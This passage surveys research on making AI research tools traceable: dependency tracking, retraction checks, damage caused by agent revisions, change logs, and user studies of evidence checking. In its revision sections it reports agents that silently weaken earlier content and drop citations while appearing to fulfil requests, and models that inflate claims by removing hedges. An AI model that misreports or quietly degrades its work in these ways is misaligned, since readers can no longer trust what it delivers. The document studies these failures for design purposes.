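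A justification can require the tool to hold some beliefs and not hold others. For example, the tool could accept S1's results on the condition that it does not believe S1 has been retracted. If the journal retracts S1, the tool adds that belief and the justification fails. The system then follows the links from S1 and re-examines only the beliefs that depend on it. The system also prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle, as two websites might if each cited the other.

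In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version that labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that would be enough to support it. In the school report, the assumptions are that particular sources are sound:

- C1 (pupils sleep longer) has the label {S1} or {S2}, since either study is enough.
- C2 (grades rise) can rest on {S1} or on {S1, S3}, since S3's finding on grades needs S1. The larger set adds nothing, so the label is just {S1}.

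If the journal retracts S1, C2 loses both supports, but S2 still supports C1. The tool should now write that the remaining study, S2, found no change in grades. C2's loss of support does not show that grades stay the same.

C3 shows why a tool needs to record links between claims as well as links to sources. If "the effect" in C3 means better grades, the claim makes no sense without C2. But C3 cites only S4, so a tool that tracked only citations would not flag C3 for review if C2 changed. The Auditable Autonomous Research standard has a "prerequisite" link that could record C3's dependence on C2.

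Truth maintenance has two limits for research tools. It treats support as all or nothing, but a correction to S1 might only halve the reported improvement in grades. The tool would then have to reweigh the evidence and update its confidence. Truth maintenance also assumes the recorded links are complete, so a model that misses S3's reliance on S1 will keep C2 after the retraction.

*DeepRewind* (2026) applies a related idea while a research agent is still working. The system tracks the agent's commitments in a graph and can roll back those it made too early. It raised the share of reference findings that the reports included by 3.6 points on average, and precision by 3.1 points. The gains are modest, but agents do seem to need some protection against early commitments. When the testers planted a claim along with supportive early evidence, a baseline agent running on GPT-4o avoided adopting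 it without independent support in only 43.8% of runs.

### Retracted papers

A dependency record is useful only if the tool detects that a source has changed, and early tests suggest that AI tools often missed such changes. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess each of 217 papers 30 times. All the papers had been retracted or had other serious problems, but none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or other such problems.

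In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without warning that the papers had been retracted. Consensus then added retraction data to its search engine and cited five of the papers in a repeat test that August. This suggests that a database of retractions can prevent many of these citations, but the tests are small and more than a year old, so they do not show how often current tools cite retracted papers without a warning.

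Checking each cited paper against a retraction database would still miss the problem with S3, a review whose finding on grades comes from a retracted trial. The review itself has not been retracted, so it would pass the check. The tool would also have to check the studies its sources rely on.

Retractions can also come late. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a highly cited 2025 meta-analysis that reported large benefits of ChatGPT for learning. Six days after it appeared, other researchers published a reanalysis that indicated substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The journal did not retract the meta-analysis until April 2026, almost a year later. Until then, a tool that checked only for retractions would have cited it without a warning. Any report that relied on it also needs revising, which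 a company can do efficiently only if it has recorded which sources each report used.

### What agents damage when they revise

Many research agents handle a request for changes by writing the report again. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called Mr Dre to measure the results. They had five agents write and then revise reports on 266 research questions, each with a list of items that a good report should cover. The feedback was a request for one missing item, a request for a change of format, or just the instruction "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

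Chen and colleagues measure success with two rates. The incorporation rate is the share of requested changes that the agent makes. The break rate is the share of previously covered items whose score falls after the revision:

break rate = items covered before and covered less well now ÷ items covered before

Suppose a report covers ten items and the user asks for an eleventh. If the agent adds it but weakens three of the original ten, the incorporation rate is 100% and the break rate is 30%. A user who checks only the requested change will think the revision went well.

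| Agent | Requested content added | Break rate, content request | Break rate, format request | Break rate, "reflect and revise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research (GPT-4.1 mini) | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

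The agents made over 90% of the requested edits, except that Perplexity made only 85.5% of the format changes. They also damaged some of the content they had covered before, from 16% of it for DR Tulu to 28% for Perplexity, averaged over the three kinds of feedback. Some of this damage was only a drop from complete to partial coverage, which also counts. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the automatic judgements and agreed with at least 95% of them.

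Citations also became less reliable. For the four agents that cite sources, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. The worst case was Perplexity's agent when Chen and colleagues asked it only to reflect and revise. Across the three question sets, its citation support fell by 55.6 to 67.4 points, and 68% of its revised reports had no citations. Its presentation scores rose by 2.5 to 6.0 points, so a reader comparing the two versions by eye could easily prefer the worse one.

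More rounds of revision did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with up to four versions of each report, agents also undid their earlier changes. The share of all requests to date that Perplexity's agent satisfied fell from 90% after its first revision to 66% by the fourth version. Agents did less damage when one message contained several requests, so users may get better results by sending all their comments together.

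Sabharwal and colleagues tested feedback on the research process, such as advice to look for quarterly company filings instead of annual totals. They ran three models in Open Deep Research on 50 tasks. The table shows changes in the overall score, out of 100, and what happened in the second round of feedback.

| Model | First round | Second round | Satisfied criteria lost in second round | Citations kept in second round |
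|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | +15.4 | +1.3 | 18.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | +11.4 | −5.0 | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +8.2 | +4.0 | 9.0% | 54.0% |

One round of feedback clearly helped, but a second did little for GPT-4.1 mini and made GPT-4.1's reports worse. Asking the agents to reflect without guidance changed their scores by less than three points. The feedback came from a model that knew which grading criteria each report had failed, so an ordinary user's comments might help less.

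Sabharwal and colleagues trace the losses to the agent rewriting each version from scratch. GPT-4.1 kept only 1.8% of the five-word sequences from its previous report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 26.7% and lost the least, though it used far more computation. Three models are too few to prove the link, but individual cases are consistent with it. In a report on the finances of the exchange company CME Group, a revision by GPT-4.1 replaced a correct profit figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from the list.

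The OpenAI models in both studies predate GPT-5, so today's agents may do better. Chen and colleagues also tested the stronger o3 version of OpenAI's agent on ten questions, and its break rate after requests for content was still 19.1%. The newest model in either study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash from April 2026, lost the fewest criteria in the second round. Neither study ran the agent again without feedback as a control, so some of the damage may be ordinary variation between runs.

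### Limiting the change and recording it

A more reliable design would edit only the claims that the new evidence affects. The tool could use its dependency record to find those claims and have ordinary software copy everything else unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested a weaker version of this idea by giving the report to a separate editing model. For requests to add content, the break rate of OpenAI's agent fell from 29.6% to 10.7% on 75 questions. However, citation support fell by 30.4 points with the editor and 22.2 points without it. A tool therefore has to protect the links between claims and sources as well as the text.

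Even a small edit can strengthen a claim. Jha and colleagues propose evidence-locked revision to prevent this. An edit may improve clarity or structure, but any new figure, comparison, citation or interpretation requires checking the evidence again. The tool may not turn an assumption into a fact or remove an uncertainty label without the paper author's approval.

In a preliminary test, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 revised three invented paragraphs of cautious results after being asked for a "more polished and compelling" version. A revision counted as drifting if it added an unsupported number or a superlative, or removed a hedge. Without the rules, all 45 revisions drifted. With them, 63% of GPT-4o mini's and 60% of GPT-5.2's still did. The measure is crude, since removing a redundant "may" counts as drift, and the request for compelling prose invited stronger claims. With the rules, added superlatives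 fell from 56 to none, but the models still removed many hedges. Instructions alone are therefore not enough, and software could compare the numbers, citations and hedges in the two versions before accepting an edit.

The reader also needs a record of what changed. A claim-level change log lists each affected claim with its old wording, its new wording and the reason. After the retraction of S1, the log for the school report could look like this:

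| Claim | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Pupils sleep longer (S1, S2) | Pupils sleep longer (S2) | Journal retracted S1 |
| C2 | Grades rise (S1, S3) | The remaining study found no change in grades (S2) | Journal retracted S1, and S3 relied on it |
| C3 | The effect holds in all schools (S4) | Removed | Depended on C2, and S4 covers one school |

C1 belongs in the log even though its wording hasn't changed, because it now rests on one study instead of two. The logged reasons should come from recorded events where possible, not from the model's later account.

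A side-by-side view of two versions, with additions and deletions marked, makes a missing paragraph easy to spot. It works well for small edits but not for a regenerated report. If only 1.8% of the old version's five-word sequences remain in the new one, almost everything will appear as changed. The tool should then match the claims in the two versions and show which were added, dropped, strengthened or weakened.

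No known study has tested whether readers benefit from seeing a research tool's revision history. A log could plausibly help them see which of their own decisions to reconsider. It could also cause them to miss one important change among 40 small ones, or make a tool look more careful than it is. A useful experiment would give some people only the latest version and others the change log as well, then count how many undermined claims each group noticed.

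### Living reviews and claims that age

Medical researchers already publish conclusions that they expect to revise. In a living systematic review, they repeat their search at regular intervals, add new studies and publish each update as a new version. LLAMA LIMA applies this method to research on generative AI and mathematics learning, with a new version every two months. Its sixth version, from November 2026, opens with a summary of what changed. Strohmaier and colleagues added five studies and removed two, for a total of 37, and the estimated benefit fell from 0.57 to 0.52 standard deviations.

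That version also gives the date of the last search (1 October 2026), the month of the next one and a list of changes to the methods. Readers can therefore judge whether a recent study is likely to be missing and see that the researchers changed their analysis as well as their data. Research tools could copy most of this format with little work. Repeating the search takes more work, and an agent that rewrote the whole report every two months could introduce new damage each time.

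Some claims need to be checked more often than others. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 publications that tested AI models. The newest model in each was typically 281 days old when the work appeared. In 35 of the publications, at least one of the models already had a successor, and only three had clearly repeated some of their tests with a newer model. Iacono chose the publications by hand, so the figures do not describe the whole field.

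Iacono argues for updating individual claims rather than whole papers. Claims about what current AI systems can do, how they rank or what they cost go out of date quickly. Findings about people and institutions, such as how much students trust AI, often last longer. Including the date in a claim also helps. "GPT-4o, tested in September 2024, got 68% right" stays true after a new model appears, while "Language models get 68% right" may not.

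For claims that are likely to change, Iacono recommends setting a review date or an event that triggers a review, such as the release of a successor. The update should appear as a new dated version that leaves the original intact. In the earlier Sacramento heat pump question, a claim about a rebate could be set for review when the rebate ends, while a claim about how heat pumps work would hardly need a review date. Iacono has not tested whether people would classify claims consistently or make better decisions with this proposed scheme.

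## Whether readers check when the evidence is exposed

An evidence trail prevents errors only if somebody uses it. Checking takes time, and most checks on a fairly accurate tool find nothing wrong, so a sensible reader will skip many of them. The checking cost is the time and effort a reader needs to verify one claim. If *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *L* is the loss from relying on it when it is wrong and *c* is the checking cost, a check pays when

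*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 5% of a tool's claims are wrong and each wrong claim causes the reader 60 minutes of repair work later. Checking a claim then saves 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, so a five-minute check is not worth making. Linking the claim to the exact passage that supports it may cut the check to one minute, which makes it worthwhile even though the tool is no more accurate.

This version assumes that a check always finds the error. If a check finds only a share *d* of errors, the expected saving is *p* × *d* × *L*. In the same example, a check that catches half of the errors would save 1.5 minutes on average.

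### Whether accurate tools need a trail

When mistakes do little harm, the model supports the objection that evidence trails become clutter as tools improve. It does not support that objection when mistakes do serious harm.

| Error rate | Loss from one error | Expected saving | Five-minute check pays? | One-minute check pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | No | Yes |
| 1% | 60 minutes | 36 seconds | No | No |
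| 1% | 10 hours | 6 minutes | Yes | Yes |

If the error rate is 1% and an error would waste 60 minutes, the reader should accept the claim without checking it. If the claim will go into a published policy and an error would take ten hours to fix, the reader should check it with or without a trail, though having the trail saves four minutes.

A trail can help readers choose which claims to check, but a tool's average accuracy cannot. Suppose 95 of a report's 100 claims each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other five each have an 81% chance. The average chance of error is 5%, so a reader who knows only the average would skip every five-minute check. A trail might show that those five claims each rest on one news article, as C3 does in the school example. Checking one of them would save about 49 minutes on average. Someone also has to check a sample of a tool's claims to establish that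 it is accurate.

Readers seldom know *p* or *L*, and they may misjudge both. Experiments show what they actually do.

### PaperTrail

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for asking a chatbot about scientific papers. It has three panels, with the user's own text on the left, the chat in the middle, and claims and evidence from the papers on the right.

Before the session, a language model splits each paper into claims, and software attaches similar passages as possible evidence. When the chatbot answers a question, the model splits the answer into claims too and matches them with relevant claims from the papers. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights its match in the right panel. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer includes, and red cards show relevant claims that it leaves out. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the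 answer covers. In the school example, S2's finding on grades would appear on a red card.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface, in random order. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence opened the exact source text. The study therefore compares two ways of exposing evidence and does not show what happens when readers are shown none.

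| Measure | Source text only | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. Participants became more wary of the model but kept about as much of its text.

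Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations. Learning a new interface may have taken effort away from editing. Participants may have distrusted the model but trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems. Or the interface may have raised trust for some people and lowered it for others, so that the changes don't show in the averages. Time pressure probably also mattered. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, and over half the participants complained that they lacked time. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

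The checking-cost model suggests a similar explanation. PaperTrail may have raised participants' estimate of *p*, but it did little to lower *c* because its screen was slow and crowded. The loss *L* was also close to zero, because nobody was going to use the edited drafts.

Some of the fall in trust may instead have come from irritation with the interface, since people who found PaperTrail less usable also trusted the model less (a correlation of 0.73). The study also doesn't establish that the lower level of trust was more accurate.

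### What edit distance misses

The reliance score depends on how many words a participant changed. Software removes common words such as "the", counts the additions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text, and calculates

reliance = 1 − (number of changes ÷ number of words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing. If a draft has 150 words counted in the score, a participant who corrects its one false figure scores 0.99, while one who replaces half the words with synonyms scores 0.50 without checking anything. A participant who verifies every claim and finds them all correct scores 1, the same as one who never reads the draft. One participant in the study made no edits and spent the time questioning the chatbot to verify its answers.

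Nobody graded the edited texts, so we don't know whether PaperTrail's users removed more errors. The sample was also small and the scores varied widely, so the study could easily have missed a modest change. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed it, some because delays had kept them from using the system properly. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people can become more distrustful without rewriting more, but weak evidence that a detailed trail fails to help them catch errors.

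### Evidence one click away

Readers often ignore links to sources. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people answer factual questions with help from a language model that sometimes listed its sources. Participants clicked a source only 22–28% of the time, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The rate was similar in Melumad and Yun's experiment with linked summaries, described earlier.

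Warren, Sun and colleagues got a very different result when they put the evidence in the same window. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a small language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents, each in a box they could open. They then chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

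A plausible reason for the difference is that checking took less effort, since readers did not have to leave the page or work out which of several links was relevant. But the experiment did not compare nearby evidence with distant evidence, and other features may have encouraged checking. The task was explicitly about fact-checking, and participants had up to five minutes per claim with nothing else to do. They also may not have read the documents they opened, and someone reading a 40-claim report before a meeting would probably open fewer.

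Participants used the model's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, so they could to some extent tell right verdicts from wrong ones. But because everyone had access to the evidence, the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

Evidence can mislead readers even when they don't know its source. Warren, Sun and colleagues removed the names of the sources to prevent people from relying on reputation. Some participants then tried to guess which documents were reliable from their language and format, and treated statistics as a sign of quality. A passage full of numbers may persuade readers much as a polished report does.

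### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can affect readers even if they never look at the source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 303 people in March 2024 for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each person asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some groups saw citations to pages that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw citations to random pages from other participants' questions.

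Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant. In a statistical model that adjusted for demographics, real citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and random citations by 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their figures for the random group alone do not establish this. A rough calculation from the number of ratings puts the standard error of the 0.13-point increase at about 0.11, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person supplied ten ratings. The conclusion is more plausible, though, because participants saw only a number such as [1] and had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. For the other 90%, a random citation looked the same as a real one, so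 the presence of a number probably accounts for most of the increase in trust. Much of the gap between real and random citations may reflect differences between the people in each group.

People who hovered over a citation also gave lower trust ratings. This may be because people who doubt an answer are more inclined to check it, as Ding and colleagues had predicted, so it does not show that checking lowers trust. Hovering was also a very weak check, because it revealed a page's address but not whether the page supported the answer. Seeing a random address did not measurably lower people's trust in later answers.

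In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. The two results are compatible, since Ding and colleagues measured trust in answers of unknown accuracy, while Kim's team measured whether people accepted answers the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Kim's team had also chosen sources with correct, high-quality information. Few participants clicked on the sources, so Warren, Sun and colleagues suspect that the sources' reputations partly explain the effect. This benefit may not carry over to research tools, whose citations look equally respectable whether or not the cited page supports the claim.

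### Passages and explanations

A tool can also make checking easier by selecting passages for the reader or by explaining why its answer is right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared both with giving people the whole source. In the study, 162 people judged 15 answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about conservation. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong.

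One group had the full article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer. The last group saw an explanation by a language model that the researchers had prompted to justify the answer even when it was wrong.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
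| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but they hide a large difference in the kinds of mistake people made. The accuracy and acceptance rates imply how many wrong answers each group caught. With 30% of answers wrong,

share of wrong answers caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

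This gives about 74% with the full article, 81% with passages and 41% with explanations. The rate of the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer, was 16% with passages, 9% with the article and 2% with explanations. People who read the explanations accepted nearly every answer, which happened to be the right decision 70% of the time.

These rates can be put into the checking-cost model to compare the methods. Suppose again that 5% of claims are wrong and an error wastes 60 minutes. After checking time is subtracted, passages save about 1.9 minutes per claim, the full article saves 1.4, and explanations, the quickest method, save 0.8. The full article does better than passages if wrongly rejecting a correct claim wastes more than about seven minutes. The calculation assumes that people would be as alert when 5% of claims are wrong as they were when 30% were, which is doubtful.

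Irons and colleagues also found that the three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations and probably more accurate than those with passages, though the latter difference was not significant. Most important conclusions in a research report are of this harder kind, since they combine findings from several places.

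### Why explanations mislead in some experiments

Kim and colleagues also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while visible inconsistencies in an answer reduced reliance on wrong ones. In their review of this research, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) suggest a reason. A source makes an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without helping people verify it. People who saw explanations in Kim's experiment also asked fewer follow-up questions.

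*Show me the evidence* seems to conflict with this. One group saw an explanation of the model's verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty. The groups used wrong verdicts 39%, 32% and 36% of the time, respectively, and the differences were not significant.

Where the evidence appeared probably explains much of the disagreement. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the explanation replaced the article, so readers had nothing to compare it with. They had also read that a different AI would check each answer, which made the explanation sound like an independent verdict. Warren, Sun and colleagues placed the explanation next to the evidence, and it referred to particular parts of the documents. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the model's logic this way.

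Explanations still reduced checking in that experiment. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those with one. Participants with explanations did not follow wrong verdicts noticeably more often, perhaps because an explanation that quotes the evidence gives readers part of what they would have found in the documents. Readers would lose that protection if the tool misquoted its sources. Designers should therefore treat an explanation as a guide to the evidence and keep the evidence visible.

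### Errors in displayed reasoning

Some tools display the model's written reasoning as well as its sources. Even if that reasoning is faithful, readers still have to notice its flaws. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an image of an everyday moral situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict. In most cases, the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

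| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants were much worse at noticing a missing step than a contradiction or something invented. Some of the 39.4% may have been guessing, because 15.5% reported an error where there was none. A missing step leaves nothing on the page to notice, such as two conflicting statements to compare. Participants may also have thought some missing steps were too obvious to state.

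Participants who missed an error trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as those who had read reasoning without errors. Those who reported the error rated their trust at only 1.99. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors (40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording) but did not change their trust, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed that they had become less careful.

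Moral judgements about images differ a great deal from research reports, and asking people about errors prompted them to look for some. Readers who aren't asked could well do worse. The weakness also matters in practice, because missing steps were the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six models when no errors had been planted.

Another model can help find missing steps if it is given the right instructions. One model detected 31% of the missing steps when asked a general question about errors and 90% when asked specifically about omissions, but with the specific question it also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning. Lists of what an answer left out, such as PaperTrail's red cards, are a more direct remedy because readers can inspect them.

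### Trust does not predict checking very well

The evidence that distrust leads people to check is mixed. If it does, designers could increase checking by making users more sceptical. Ding and colleagues found that people hovered over citations more often when they trusted an answer less. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the system less reported using the evidence more, though the correlation was modest (−0.29).

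Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them young and studying or working in technical fields, and found no link between general trust in chatbots and reported checking. Two thirds agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. The correlation between this answer and general trust was 0.01. Excluding five people who had given the same response to every item changed it to −0.12, which is still compatible with no link.

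Ding and colleagues recorded reactions to individual answers, whereas Pyae asked about habits. A person can routinely check every statistic, however much they trust the tool, and also look again when an answer seems odd. Pyae's survey used one question for trust and one for checking, so it could have missed a weak relationship between them.

Two thirds of respondents say they double-check, but readers hovered over citations in only 9.8% of answers. Some of the gap may come from people exaggerating to appear careful. But double-checking can also mean searching elsewhere or asking a colleague, and people check less when nothing depends on the answer. PaperTrail reports the opposite case, in which trust fell but editing stayed the same. Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend measuring scepticism, verification and reliance separately. They also distinguish attempted from successful verification,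 because a reader can open the right source and still miss the error.

### Half a million replies to chatbots

Studies of real conversations avoid the artificial tasks of experiments but provide less information about each reader. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each one. The conversations came from a collection of publicly shared chats with four services and a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

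Among those answers, 31.9% (roughly 118,000) invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% (about 4,900) contained a web address. A phrase such as "according to the official notice" suggests that evidence exists without giving the reader a way to inspect it.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of cases. The study counted "Where does it say that?" as checking, "The notice says Monday" as challenging, and carrying on as accepting. A language model assigned the labels. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model had missed.

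The transcripts leave out most of what a designer would want to know:

- They do not record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. A user who opened a source, confirmed the answer and moved on counts as accepting it.
- The analysis excludes answers that received no reply, including those that users may have left the chat to verify.
- A dispute does not show that the answer was wrong, and acceptance does not show that the user relied on it.
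- The collections did not preserve every source that the services displayed, so 1.33% may understate the evidence users could see.

Asking the chatbot to confirm a claim is also a poor check, because the same system made the claim. A model may abandon a correct answer when the user expresses doubt (see the section on revision).

Users were more likely both to check and to challenge answers that invoked authority or expressed uncertainty. This seems to conflict with the laboratory finding that citations raise trust, but an appeal to authority without a link may prompt users to ask where the evidence is. Such appeals may also be more common on subjects that people argue about. The study cannot separate these explanations. Uncertain language was the only feature linked slightly more strongly to checking than to challenging, which suggests that it sometimes leads users to ask for evidence instead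 of offering a correction.

### Making readers commit first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must think before accepting its answer. In its best-known form, users make a judgement before seeing the AI's. For the school question, before displaying C2, a tool could show the reader the results of S1 and S2 and ask whether grades rise. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such techniques reduced people's overreliance on AI suggestions when making decisions about nutrition.

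In a 2025 trial by Jessica Bo and colleagues, 400 people worked on logic problems from a law school admission test and on numerical estimates. The trial compared three changes to a language model's advice: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words with high model uncertainty, and advice that implied an answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out themselves.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise the results as favouring simple disclaimers. Highlighting also reduced overreliance, as did withholding the answer, but both often took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice as well as rejecting incorrect advice. This is probably because participants also rejected more correct advice.

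Blanchard and colleagues judge the evidence for general warnings weak and mixed. In one study they cite, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail did better, and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. With such a description, readers can raise *p* for the claims that most need checking, whereas a general warning is a reason to raise it for every claim and doesn't help them choose which to check.

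Forcing readers to check also makes a tool more work to use. They may find it annoying, look for ways around it or stop using the tool. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe PaperTrail as a kind of deliberate friction and think they made it too burdensome, although participants could ignore the cards.

The checking-cost model suggests keeping such friction for a few important claims. If a tool requires half a minute of thought about each of 40 claims, the reader spends 20 minutes on them. If 5% of claims are wrong and each missed error wastes five minutes, catching every error would save only 15 seconds per claim on average, less than the 30 seconds the pause takes. If each missed error wastes 60 minutes, the pause saves time overall when it leads the reader to catch more than one error in six.

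A forced judgement best suits questions with a few definite answers, as in a logic test. The reader of a literature review may have no prior opinion about its conclusion, and a guess would add little. A tool could instead prompt the reader to do something more limited, such as open the strongest contrary study before copying C2 into a slide. That study is S2, which the report cites only for sleep.

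## How answer, evidence, uncertainty and history fit in one tool

For each claim, a research tool could keep one record of everything a reader needs to judge it, and show as much of that record as the reader asks for. The record would contain the claim, the passages for and against it, the reasoning that connects them, the tool's confidence in the claim, the checks made on it and its earlier wordings. Several products offer parts of this, but their documentation does not describe a complete version.

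### A record for one claim

Suppose the tool in the school example rereads S2 in full after delivering its report. It discovers that its notes had covered S2's result on sleep but not its result on grades. With the invented study sizes and results used earlier, the record for C2 could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Later school starts raise pupils' grades |
| Wording in the report | "It is unclear whether later starts raise grades. One small trial found better grades, but a larger study found no change." |
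| Supporting passages | S1, results section: grades 0.20 standard deviations higher (200 pupils). S3 repeats this result and adds no new data |
| Contrary passages | S2, results section: no difference in grades (800 pupils). Two further searches for studies with no effect returned nothing relevant |
| Inference | S1 and S2 disagree. Weighted by size, their average is 0.04, close to zero |
| Confidence and its basis | Weak evidence, because a small trial and a larger study disagree. No probability given, because nobody has tested the tool's calibration on such claims |
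| Checks | Software found both passages in the stored papers. A second model agreed that S1 supports the claim and S2 contradicts it. No person has checked |
| History | Version 1 said "Grades rise" (S1, S3). Version 2 corrects it, because the notes on S2 had left out grades |

The tool needs separate fields for a claim and its wording. As the tool collects evidence for and against the claim, the claim stays the same, but its wording changes with the balance of that evidence.

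Ordinary software can fill in passage locations, dates and old wording. A model has to write the inference and judge whether a passage supports the claim, so those entries need a label naming the model. The entry for checks should also include who or what did the checking, because a reader may otherwise take "checked" to mean that a person read S2.

### One record at three depths

Most readers need only a small part of this record, so the tool can show it as a sentence, as a card that opens beside the sentence, or in full.

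| Depth | What the reader sees for C2 |
|---|---|
| Sentence | "It is unclear whether later starts raise grades. One small trial found better grades, but a larger study found no change." |
| Card | For: S1, 200 pupils. Against: S2, 800 pupils. S3 repeats S1. Weak evidence. Checked by a model, not by a person. Corrected once |
| Full trail | Every field of the record, the stored papers with the passages highlighted, the queries, the subagents' notes and both versions of the report |

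The full trail should also identify the system that produced the report. *Towards AI-Supported Research* (Auer, Oelen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the model's name and version, the prompts and the tools it used. Researchers would publish this information alongside their papers in a machine-readable form.

All three depths should come from the same record. If a model writes a new summary for each depth, the card could omit S2 while the trail still includes it. Conklin and North propose that a summary should keep any unresolved disagreements and a count of the steps it hides. Software could enforce part of this by refusing to display a card for C2 that omits the contrary passage.

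### What to show first

Anything that would change the reader's decision belongs in the sentence, since many readers never open a source or a card. S2's contrary result therefore has to appear there. The sentence already mentions only one trial, so the fact that S3 repeats S1 can go on the card. C1, which two studies support, needs only ordinary citations. Readers would probably stop noticing warnings if every sentence carried one.

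A tool can also suggest which claims to check first. Conklin and North propose ranking each item *v* by

*S*(*v*) = *U*(*v*) × *D*(*v*)

where *U* indicates uncertainty and *D* is the weight of the conclusions that depend on the item. Suppose the original C2, "Grades rise", has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a weight of 10, because the reader's decision rests on it. C3, the claim about all schools, has an uncertainty of 0.9 but a weight of only 4. C2 scores 5 and C3 scores 3.6, so the reader should start with C2 even though C3 is more likely to be wrong.

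The formula leaves out checking time. If C2 takes five minutes to check and C3 takes half a minute, C3 scores 7.2 points per minute and C2 scores 1, so a reader with little time should start with C3. Conklin and North call their rule a design hypothesis and plan to compare it with ranking by uncertainty alone and by consequence alone. They also want serious contradictions to stay visible whatever their score.

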